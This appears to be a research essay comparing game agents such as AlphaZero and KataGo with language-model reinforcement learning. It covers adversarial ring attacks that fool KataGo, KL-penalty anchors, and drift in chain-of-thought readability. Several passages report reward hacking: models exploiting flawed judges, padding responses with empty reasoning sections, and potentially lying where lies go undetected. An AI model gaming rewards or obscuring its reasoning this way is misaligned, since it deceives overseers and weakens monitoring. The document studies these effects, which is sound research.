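A program can choose a human move for reasons no human would have. To find out whether AlphaZero represents chess in human terms, researchers use *probes*, simple formulas that try to read a concept from the network's internal activity. Let z be the list of numbers that one layer produces for a position. A linear probe predicts the value of a concept as

w · z + b,

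where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers fit both on some positions and then test the predictions on others. If the probe predicts the concept well, the layer contains information about it in an easily readable form.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that probes could accurately predict many human concepts from the trained network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game and was not rewarded for humanlike play. It also reports that many concepts became predictable during training around the time the program's knowledge of openings was developing quickly.

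This comparison over time matters because some concepts are easy to read from any chess network. For example, a probe might detect which side has more pieces even before training, because that only requires counting the pieces on the board. If a concept becomes easier to predict as the program improves, training is probably part of the reason.

But a successful probe does not establish that the network uses the concept to choose moves. A network may contain numbers that vary with king safety but serve some other purpose. To test whether the network uses those numbers to assess king safety, researchers would have to change them and see whether the program's moves change as expected.

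AlphaZero learned these concepts without human games, so finding them with probes in an agent first trained on human games would not show that they had survived from that training. As with move-match rates, only a difference from an agent trained from scratch would suggest human influence.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people do not have. It first used spectral analysis, which breaks the network's activity into separate patterns, to compare activity on AlphaZero's games with activity on human games. AlphaZero's games produced patterns that the human games did not. It then used earlier versions of AlphaZero to find complex positions and extracted new concepts from them.

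Four of the world's top grandmasters studied example positions for these concepts and became better at finding AlphaZero's moves in positions that used the same ideas. This suggests that exceptional players, at least, can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar play. Four participants are too few to show how many other players could learn such ideas, and the study covered only some of AlphaZero's concepts. It is also hard to tell exactly what a grandmaster has learned, because a single plan can combine several concepts.

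The study suggests that AlphaZero differs from people partly because they have different aims. AlphaZero learns to evaluate positions as if both sides will play optimally. A grandmaster with little time left may prefer a slightly worse position that is easier to play.

### People who learn from agents

If people can learn from agents, the standard for humanlike play changes over time. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) notes that many enthusiasts and professionals have used KataGo as a playing partner and to analyze games since it appeared in 2019. In StarCraft II, some people adopted SCC's strategy of landing large numbers of Vikings.

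An agent's measured resemblance to people can rise without any change in the agent, because people learn from its games. Suppose the agent always plays an opening move that 5 percent of professionals used to choose. If 60 percent choose it after studying the agent's games, the agent's match rate in that position rises from 5 to 60 percent. A researcher who looked only at the later games might wrongly conclude that the agent had learned the move from people.

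For this reason, tests for surviving human habits should use human games played before strong agents were available. A system meant to cooperate with today's players needs recent games instead, because it has to fit in with how they play.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

A weakness can survive self-play if no copy of the agent ever finds it. Self-play should remove the weaknesses that copies do find, because a copy earns reward by exploiting them. Wang and colleagues searched for surviving weaknesses in KataGo by training another program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

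The adversary started from random weights and played against fixed copies of KataGo, first an early version and then stronger ones with more search. During its own search, it could use KataGo's network to predict replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. After a simple rule was added to prevent this, the researchers trained a second adversary against the repaired program, using about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

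The second adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones around a smaller group, and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the threat only one move before it loses the ring. The table shows the adversary's results against KataGo without the repair.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
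|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, so more search is not a practical defense.

The adversary plays Go badly and loses to most amateurs. It relies on its opponent making a mistake that people would easily avoid. Although it had trained only against KataGo, it also won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Even these low win rates are remarkable for a program that amateurs can beat.

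People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and coauthor of the study, learned it from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. *Human games*, a collection of his games, reports that he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server in 14 of 15 games. He also won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 simulations per move. He beat the KataGo bot again after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would almost certainly beat anyone.

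### Why the ring fools the network

To judge whether a group of stones is safe, a player counts its *liberties*, the empty points next to it. The opponent captures the group by filling them all. In a discussion of the post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's author, David Wu, suggested that the mistake comes from how the network counts liberties. He thinks it passes partial totals from stone to stone, which works for a group that branches like a tree. If the group forms a large ring, the totals can travel around it and the network may count the same liberties several times, so the group looks safer than it is.

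Wu supports this with edited positions. When he broke the ring but left the rest of the fight unchanged, the network evaluated the position correctly. He said he was more than 70 percent confident in the general explanation, which also relies on such rings being rare. He estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in less than 0.1 percent of games. Among top professionals, a notable case occurs only every few years and usually makes the news. Self-play would therefore have put little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated way of counting.

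Part of the explanation depends on KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighboring points. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the board. An adversary using rings still won 78 percent of its games against this program. The weakness therefore doesn't require a convolutional network, although the convolutional design could still contribute to it in KataGo.

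### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of the program's self-play games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo that used only 32 simulations per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47 percent of its games against the same network with 4,096 simulations per move.

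Tseng and colleagues then tested later versions of KataGo, which had trained on such positions for longer. They also alternated between training an adversary and training a KataGo-based agent, for nine rounds. All the results in the table are against adversaries that were newly trained or trained further.

| Agent under attack | Method of attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
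| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Unnecessary gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Agent after nine rounds of the arms race | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Agent after nine rounds of the arms race | Ring, with a different adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones because it expects to capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's groups that had seemed dead survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network received an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

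The defenses did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81 percent of its games after the arms race won only about 4 percent when the agent had 4,096 simulations. But agents that had learned to handle one kind of ring still failed against others that people would find very similar. A person who understands why a ring is in danger doesn't need separate practice with each size and location.

These results show that an agent's average match with human moves is a poor guide to its worst play. In the test by Jacob and colleagues, KataGo matched human moves in about 43 percent of professional positions, but a test of that kind would almost never include a large ring of stones. An agent could therefore match human moves much more often and still have the same weakness.

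### Would human games have helped?

Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues trained adversaries only against agents that had learned by self-play. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the problem, because an agent that only plays an opponent with its own strengths and habits may not explore enough. This raises the question of whether learning from people would have prevented the mistake.

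*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested two Go networks against the ring adversary from 24 openings, with 30 games for each. The network that combined convolutional and transformer layers, which had learned only from human games, lost to the attack less often than the purely convolutional one. The attack still sometimes succeeded, and the study suggests that self-play training might lower its success rate further.

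The adversary in this test had learned to beat KataGo. One trained against the human-trained network would probably have done better against it, since further training helped against each of KataGo's defenses. The comparison also concerns the design of the networks, so it does not show whether human games made either network safer than self-play would have. A direct test would train two agents that differ only in a penalty for departing from human play, then train a new adversary against each with the same computing power.

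Such a penalty may not help much. If Wu's estimate is right, a collection of 100,000 human games contains fewer than 100 with a large, vulnerable ring, so an imitation policy has few chances to learn how people play in this situation. A person who has never seen such a ring can still count its liberties one at a time, but the game records contain only the moves, not the counting.

Training against more varied opponents may be a better defense. Both teams mention using a population of agents, as in AlphaStar's league, where the exploiters' task was to find weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues searched the whole league for rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which one agent reliably beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. They found about 3 million cycles that included at least one exploiter but only about 200 among main agents alone. The main agents therefore had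 few weaknesses of this kind against one another, but they could still share a weakness that no agent in the league had found, as copies of KataGo did.

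## What the game results suggest about language models

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its policy gives a probability to every possible next token. Developers first train the model to predict text that people wrote, so it begins as an imitation policy for human writing in general. They usually continue with *supervised fine-tuning*, the same kind of training on selected examples of good answers, and then apply reinforcement learning.

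Language models resemble the game agents that started from human games. Among those agents, DNVI had no penalty for departing from human play and drifted away from it, while AlphaStar and Diplodocus were trained with such a penalty. Which of these a language model resembles more depends on how its developers carry out the last stage of training.

### From human feedback to checkable rewards

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then trains to earn high scores from the reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the total reward as

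r − β D(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the reward model's score, π is the language model's policy and β plays the part of the anchor strength λ. The *reference model* π_ref is usually a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning. A human-regularized game agent has the same objective, but its anchor learned only from human games. The reference model has already been through supervised fine-tuning, and some developers fine-tune on text that other language models wrote.

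*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* trains a language model on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as problems in mathematics and programming. If the task is to add up the prime numbers below 20, an answer of 77 earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0. The model writes several answers to each question, training makes the correct ones more probable, and the cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times with the same questions. The model writes out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before each answer, but the reward usually depends on the answer alone.

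Developers can use either kind of reward with or without the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when β is zero, the objective depends only on expected reward and no longer involves the starting model. A language model trained without the penalty is therefore in the same situation as DNVI.

### What developers do with the penalty

In 2025, many developers of reasoning models removed the penalty. The textbook lists Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero, Skywork OR-1 and RAGEN as examples and gives two reasons. The first is that training runs had become longer and developers wanted the models to explore more. The second is that checkable rewards are harder to exploit than a reward model's scores, so the penalty seemed less necessary. *DAPO* (2025), whose training method other researchers have since used, drops the penalty because a model that learns to reason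 at length moves far from its starting point anyway.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero falls between the two groups. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning directly from a model that had only learned to predict text. The penalty had a weight of 0.001, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. The run lasted 10,400 steps, so it used 26 reference models.

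Neither setting constrains the model tightly. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, a weight of 0.001 limits the divergence to 1,000 nats per answer, which rules out very little. Replacing the reference loosens the limit further. If each of the 26 stages reached its best policy and the rewards stayed the same, the model could move as far as with one fixed reference and a weight of about 0.00004. These figures are rough because DeepSeek's algorithm rescales the rewards within each group of answers.

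*ARMOR* (2026) also uses a moving reference, which is the best version of the model so far, and says this matches what is done in practice in long training runs. TStarBot-X used a similar moving reference, but together with a fixed human anchor.

DeepSeek's newer models have anchors of another kind. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company first trains more than ten expert models, each by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its own field. A single student model then writes answers and learns to minimize

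Σ wᵢ D(π ‖ πᵢ),

where πᵢ is the policy of expert i and wᵢ is its weight. The formula looks like a human-regularized agent's penalty, but it pulls the student toward policies that reinforcement learning has already changed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) calls this sequence of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation from experts the standard approach.

Developers still use the ordinary penalty when rewards come from a reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) recommends it when training on human preferences collapses early. The usual practice thus seems to depend on the reward. The evidence is weaker for 2026 than for 2025 because the textbook's list of model reports ends in December 2025. Most of the models on the list have open weights, so other companies may do things differently.

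| Training method | What the penalty refers to | Closest game agents |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback with a KL penalty | The model before reinforcement learning | AlphaStar, Diplodocus |
| Checkable rewards without a penalty, as in Magistral | Nothing | DNVI |
| Checkable rewards with a moving reference, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero | A recent version of the same model | DNVI |
| Learning from experts, as in DeepSeek-V4 | Models already trained by reinforcement learning | None |

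### How far models move from their starting point

DNVI's history suggests that a language model trained without a KL penalty should drift. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found less drift than this suggests. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics, science questions or software tool use. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning with a reward for success and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task.

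Models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier performance on unrelated tests of general knowledge, common sense, following instructions and programming. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning lost much more of it to reach the same performance on the new task. The divergence D(start ‖ trained), measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot, and accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

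Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods to find the cause. Two trained the model on answers it had just written, and two on answers from elsewhere. One method in each pair also penalized wrong answers. The two that used the model's own answers stayed closer to the starting model, whether or not they penalized mistakes, because a model that learns from its own answers can only reinforce what it already sometimes does.

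A short calculation shows how small the necessary change can be. Suppose the starting model π₀ answers a question correctly with probability p. The nearest policy that is always right keeps the correct answers in their old proportions and drops the rest. Each correct answer y then has probability π₀(y)/p, so

D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π₀(y)] = log(1/p).

This distance is 1.9 nats for a question that the model already answers correctly 15.6 percent of the time, which was DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average on a mathematics competition before training. It is 6.9 nats for a question the model gets right once in a thousand attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, a policy gradient method reaches this nearest policy without any penalty. The idealized learning rule described earlier for games gives the same result, because all correct answers earn the same reward.

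One likely reason DNVI drifted so far is that its training partners changed along with it, and so did the value of its orders. The answer to a mathematics problem stays the same throughout training, so a language model trained on such problems should be less prone to this kind of drift.

Real training does not preserve the original proportions as closely as the theory suggests. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tracked a model through training with verifiable rewards. The model's success rate on the training questions rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent with one attempt per question, but the share of questions it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell steadily.

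Training can raise a language model's average score while reducing the number of questions it can solve. Suppose a model solves one question half the time and another 2 percent of the time. Its average is 26 percent, and with 256 attempts at each question it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first rate to 85 percent and lowers the second to zero, the average rises to 42.5 percent, but the model can now solve only the first question, however many attempts it gets. The first AlphaGo's reinforcement-learned network lost variety in a similar way.

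Adding a penalty for diverging from the reference model did not prevent this. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the model did about as well on a single attempt as it did without the penalty, but much worse with 128 attempts. Most developers use D(π ‖ π_ref), the direction of the divergence that penalizes a model only lightly for neglecting things the reference often does. That alone wouldn't explain why the penalized model did worse than the unpenalized one.

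Other comparisons with and without a penalty gave mixed results. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 53.4 percent on five mathematics tests after training with the penalty and 54.0 percent without it. The paper concludes that training without the penalty did not move the model far from its starting point. Test scores cannot establish that, because two models can reach the same answers through very different reasoning.

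*APO* (2025) tested an image-and-text model. Without a penalty, the model learned to reason faster and scored higher for most of the run, but its reasoning later deteriorated and it did worse on general tests. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training collapsed easily without the penalty, and a weight of only 0.0001 prevented this. The theoretical bound is far too loose at that weight to explain the effect, so the penalty probably helped by stabilizing training.

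### Changes in how models reason

During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's chains of thought grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became frequent only after about 8,000 steps. Over the same run, the model's success rate on the mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

Not all of these changes made the model less humanlike. People also stop to say "wait" and look for a mistake, and the model had presumably learned the habit from human text. Reinforcement learning made it more common because it helped. Other changes made the reasoning harder to read. The model sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, which a reader who knows only one of the languages cannot follow. Bilingual people also mix languages, so even this is not clearly unhuman.

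DeepSeek tested a remedy on a smaller model, a *language consistency reward* equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the intended language. Consistency gradually declined during training without this reward but stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics performance about the same and slightly lowered programming performance. DeepSeek kept it for R1, the successor to R1-Zero, and began R1's training with thousands of examples of conversational, humanlike reasoning. Directly rewarding one human convention thus preserved it with little loss of performance, although a chain of thought can be entirely in English and still make little sense.

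Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, measured whether other language models could follow the reasoning. They trained three small models on school mathematics problems, some by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and some by reinforcement learning with the DAPO method, and repeated each run five times with different random seeds. They then cut each chain of thought off at various points and had three other models guess the final answer from what remained, without seeing the question. If these models can predict the answer well before the end, the reasoning is easy to follow.

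The table compares the two kinds of training at similar accuracy. A negative gap means the models trained by reinforcement learning were harder to follow than the fine-tuned ones. In the last column, the readers were other training runs of the same model and method.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Best accuracy, reinforcement learning | Best accuracy, fine-tuning | Gap, outside readers | Gap, other runs as readers |
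|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma, 1 billion parameters | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.01 | 0.39 |

Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference to how much each model had to learn. Qwen could already solve most of the problems but tended to continue with new questions after answering, so it spent much of its training learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve very few and had to find new ways of reasoning, and their language changed as they did. If this is right, drift should be greatest on the tasks that are hardest for the starting model. The formula log(1/p) supports this prediction, since a smaller p requires a larger change.

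The last column resembles the result for DORA, whose separate training runs played badly with each other. The Llama and Gemma runs also had more trouble following one another after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, which suggests each had developed its own habits. Sullivan and Koller also mention earlier experiments in which language models trained together on communication games gradually changed the meanings of words.

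The experiment compares models trained with reinforcement learning to models fine-tuned on tidy worked solutions, not to the starting models, so it does not show how much readability reinforcement learning removed. Gemma still got 88 percent of the problems wrong, and some of its reasoning may have been hard to follow because it was bad. The experiment used only three small models and one set of problems, so the explanation based on new skills is plausible but far from established.

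Larger models also show signs of the problem. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose, which found unreadable passages in the reasoning of leading models. Removing those passages made the models' answers considerably worse, so the passages seem to have been useful to the models.

### Does a higher reward require stranger language?

Sullivan and Koller prove that training with verifiable rewards permits unlimited drift, because the chain of thought can change in any way that leaves the answer correct. Supervised fine-tuning permits only limited drift, since the model must keep predicting a fixed set of texts. The first result parallels the lack of a bound on drift for game agents initialized from human play. Sullivan and Koller state explicitly that training with verifiable rewards need not produce the drift it allows.

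Another of their theorems states that any fixed limit on drift also limits the reward a model can earn. They conclude that developers must accept increasing drift to keep improving the most capable models. This may be less alarming than it sounds, because the theorem measures drift as D(human ‖ model) over the reasoning and the answer together, and that number grows when the model stops doing something people do, including making mistakes.

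Suppose people get a certain question right half the time. A model gets it right more often, but its right and wrong answers are each written exactly as people write theirs.

| Model's error rate | D(human ‖ model) | D(model ‖ human) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| 0.01% | 3.9 | 0.69 |
| 0.0001% | 6.2 | 0.69 |

As the errors disappear, drift as the theorem defines it grows without limit, even though every sentence the model writes is one a person might write. The divergence measured in the other direction never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The theorem therefore does not prove that better answers require less readable reasoning.

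Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They argue that a model that kept writing human reasoning on a problem people cannot solve would be attaching correct answers to incorrect arguments, so its words would have to change their meaning. That follows only if people never produce a correct argument. If they occasionally do, the model can learn to produce those rare arguments often. For problems that are beyond people, the model needs ideas absent from the human record, but it can still express them in ordinary language, as mathematicians do with new proofs. Experiments are needed to determine whether training leads it to do so.

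### An optimistic and a pessimistic reading

An optimist can argue from these results that human data determines where training starts, and that reinforcement learning mostly makes useful human behavior more common. Where more is needed, a light anchor to human data may be enough. The driving agents of Cornelisse and colleagues needed only 30 minutes of such data. Even AlphaGo Zero, which used no human data, found many human moves and corner sequences.

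Shenfeld and colleagues come closest to this position. They hold that, among all the ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning is biased toward those nearest to the original model. But their claim is about skills, not values, and they say the behavior of the largest models remains unknown.

The pessimistic argument is that strong optimization preserves human behavior only where the reward or a penalty requires it, and that a long enough search for reward will probably change everything else. DNVI and DORA are the best examples from games. Sullivan and Koller make this argument about language models and call the outlook for monitoring their reasoning troubling.

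DeepSeek expects a similar departure from human reasoning but regards it as an advantage. It argues that copying human thought limits a model's performance and prevents it from exploring "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero partly for this reason. The optimist and the pessimist disagree mainly about what happens with much more training and on harder tasks, so both can accept the measurements so far.

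AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence than it first appears that language models will stay humanlike under reinforcement learning. It rediscovered human moves because the rules of Go make those moves good. Rewarding a language model for correct mathematics could similarly lead it back to human mathematical ideas, but nothing in that reward would lead it back to being polite or keeping a promise of secrecy.

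There is no language model like AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ten random tokens have about a 1 in 10⁴⁷ chance of matching any particular ten-token sentence, so a model that starts from random weights would practically never earn a reward for a correct answer. Without such a model for comparison, researchers can't tell which humanlike behavior survived from the human text and which the reward would have produced anyway.

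### Rewards that a model can fool

In Go, the reward is exact, so a strange move that wins is a good move, and training can't make a loss count as a win. A reward model only estimates what people want, so a language model can find answers that the reward model overrates. DeepSeek saw this with a reward model for helpfulness, whose scores kept rising while the language model's performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek then limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

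Simple written rules can fail too. In the visual-spatial experiments, some responses satisfied the format rule with an empty reasoning section followed by an answer. When the researchers added a reward for length, some responses contained more empty sections instead of more reasoning.

The penalty offers limited protection. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to score well with a flawed judge, itself a language model, and used a stronger judge to check whether the answers were good. The trained models exploited the flawed judge in similar ways with no penalty and with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

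*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains why keeping a model close to its starting policy is not enough. A penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change. By a standard inequality, the probability of any kind of behavior can change by at most √(D/2), where D is the divergence. At 0.02 nats, a model that initially cheats 1 percent of the time can cheat at most 11 percent of the time after training. At 2 nats or more, the inequality allows any change. If the starting model already cheats often, staying close to it preserves the cheating. In their argument about imperfect imitators, Cohen and colleagues describe a related way for a model to satisfy the penalty and still behave unlike people.

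The anchor penalty sometimes compensates for a weak reward. In Nemotron-Cascade's experiments with a small reward model, a set of stabilizing techniques that included the penalty extended stable training from 350 to 950 steps. With a reward model about ten times as large, training was stable without these techniques, and results were equal or slightly better. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), the reward was the model's own certainty, which the model could raise without improving its answers. A penalty slowed the resulting collapse.

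Imperfect rewards give more reason for pessimism about language models than about game agents. A game agent that departs from human play has usually found something better by the rules of the game, but a language model that departs from human behavior may have found only a flaw in how its developers score it.

### Text with a reader and text without one

Language models need human conventions to talk to people, just as Diplomacy agents needed them to play with people. A user who cannot understand an answer will rate it badly, so human feedback directly rewards ordinary language. This gives language models an advantage over DORA, whose reward came only from games with copies of itself.

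The advantage applies mainly to the text that users see. DeepSeek applied R1's helpfulness reward only to the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning in the chain of thought. The model uses its chain of thought to produce the answer, but training changes how it writes that text and how it interprets it at the same time. Like two copies of DORA, it can therefore adopt a private convention, such as a new abbreviation or a new meaning for an old word, without losing reward.

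One would therefore expect answers to remain more human than reasoning, and most of the evidence above fits this. But answers can also pick up odd habits. Sullivan and Koller describe user complaints about "Claudish", the idiosyncratic style of Anthropic's Claude models, and give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. The complaints do not establish that reinforcement learning caused the style, but they show that having human readers doesn't guarantee plain language.

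Rewarding readable reasoning could extend the advantage to the chain of thought. DeepSeek did this for one simple property, rewarding its model for reasoning in a consistent language. A reward for seeming clear to a judge would be easier to exploit, because a model could learn to write a pleasant explanation that had little to do with how it reached its answer.

### Anchors that have already moved

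The success of Diplodocus, the Hanabi agents and the driving agents is good evidence that fixed human anchors work, but it provides little evidence about a reference model that developers replace every few hundred steps. Each replacement makes the latest behavior the new standard, and the penalty then discourages a return to the old one.

The use of reference models that had already been through reinforcement learning therefore supports the pessimist's view. In DeepSeek-V4's training, an expert could have learned an effective but unreadable way to reason, and the student would have come closer to its target by copying it. A penalty can keep a model very close to its reference even if neither behaves much like a person. To compare language models with Diplodocus, we would have to measure their distance from a model trained only on human text, rather than from the developers' most recent reference.

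Moving references can be reasonable. People solve few of the hardest problems, so a fixed human reference with a large weight would hold a model back. Han and colleagues suspected that the weak reference in their StarCraft agent had this effect. ARMOR found that at a weight of 1, the penalty resisted every change, good or bad. Developers could try a fixed human reference for style and a looser one for problem solving.

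### One game and many tasks

AlphaGo trained only on Go, while a single language model has to write letters, answer medical questions and repair software. This range of tasks can protect humanlike behavior, because reinforcement learning on mathematics gives the model no direct reason to change how it writes letters. Its letters change only as a side effect of both tasks using the same weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found small losses on unrelated tests, which suggests that this side effect can be slight, at least in a 3-billion-parameter model. APO's model lost more when it trained without a penalty, so the protection is not reliable.

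The optimistic argument from the variety of tasks also weakens as developers train on more of them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's report attributes essentially all of the model's gains to larger, more varied and more easily checked collections of tasks, including simulated environments in which the model acts as an agent. Each new environment subjects more of the model's behavior to a reward. The model may keep human conventions there if the reward reflects how people want the work done, but it is free to abandon them if the reward depends only on whether the work got done. The variety of tasks therefore supports optimism only about behavior that developers have not begun to optimize.

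### Moves and values

The game studies measured moves, scores and expert opinions. Much of the concern about language models is about values, meaning what a model tries to bring about and what it refuses to do, including in situations its developers did not foresee. A match with human behavior in common situations does not establish what a model's values are. A language model could behave as people expect in nearly every conversation but very differently in a rare one, as KataGo does when it faces a large ring of stones.

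Probes found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which was trained only to win, so finding a representation of honesty in a language model would not show that the model is honest. Researchers would have to test whether it tells the truth when a lie would earn more reward.

Preserving human behavior would not be enough to make a model honest, because people lie. Cicero needed extra controls to make it more honest than the players it imitated. A language model's reference model has also learned from people's lies as well as their honest statements. Supervised fine-tuning can favor the more honest behavior, and a fixed penalty for departing from the reference model can then help preserve it, but only to the extent that the fine-tuning succeeded.

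The game results give limited support to either optimism or pessimism about whether a language model's values survive reinforcement learning. They make it likely that habits with no effect on reward can change during long training without an anchor, such as a penalty for departing from a fixed reference. Whether a model's values are such habits depends on the tasks. If a model serves users through honest work, the reward favors honesty when its developers can detect lies and lying when they can't. To measure the effect of an anchor, researchers could train two copies of a language model on the same tasks, only one with the penalty, and then test both in situations where dishonesty is advantageous and that are unlike any in training.
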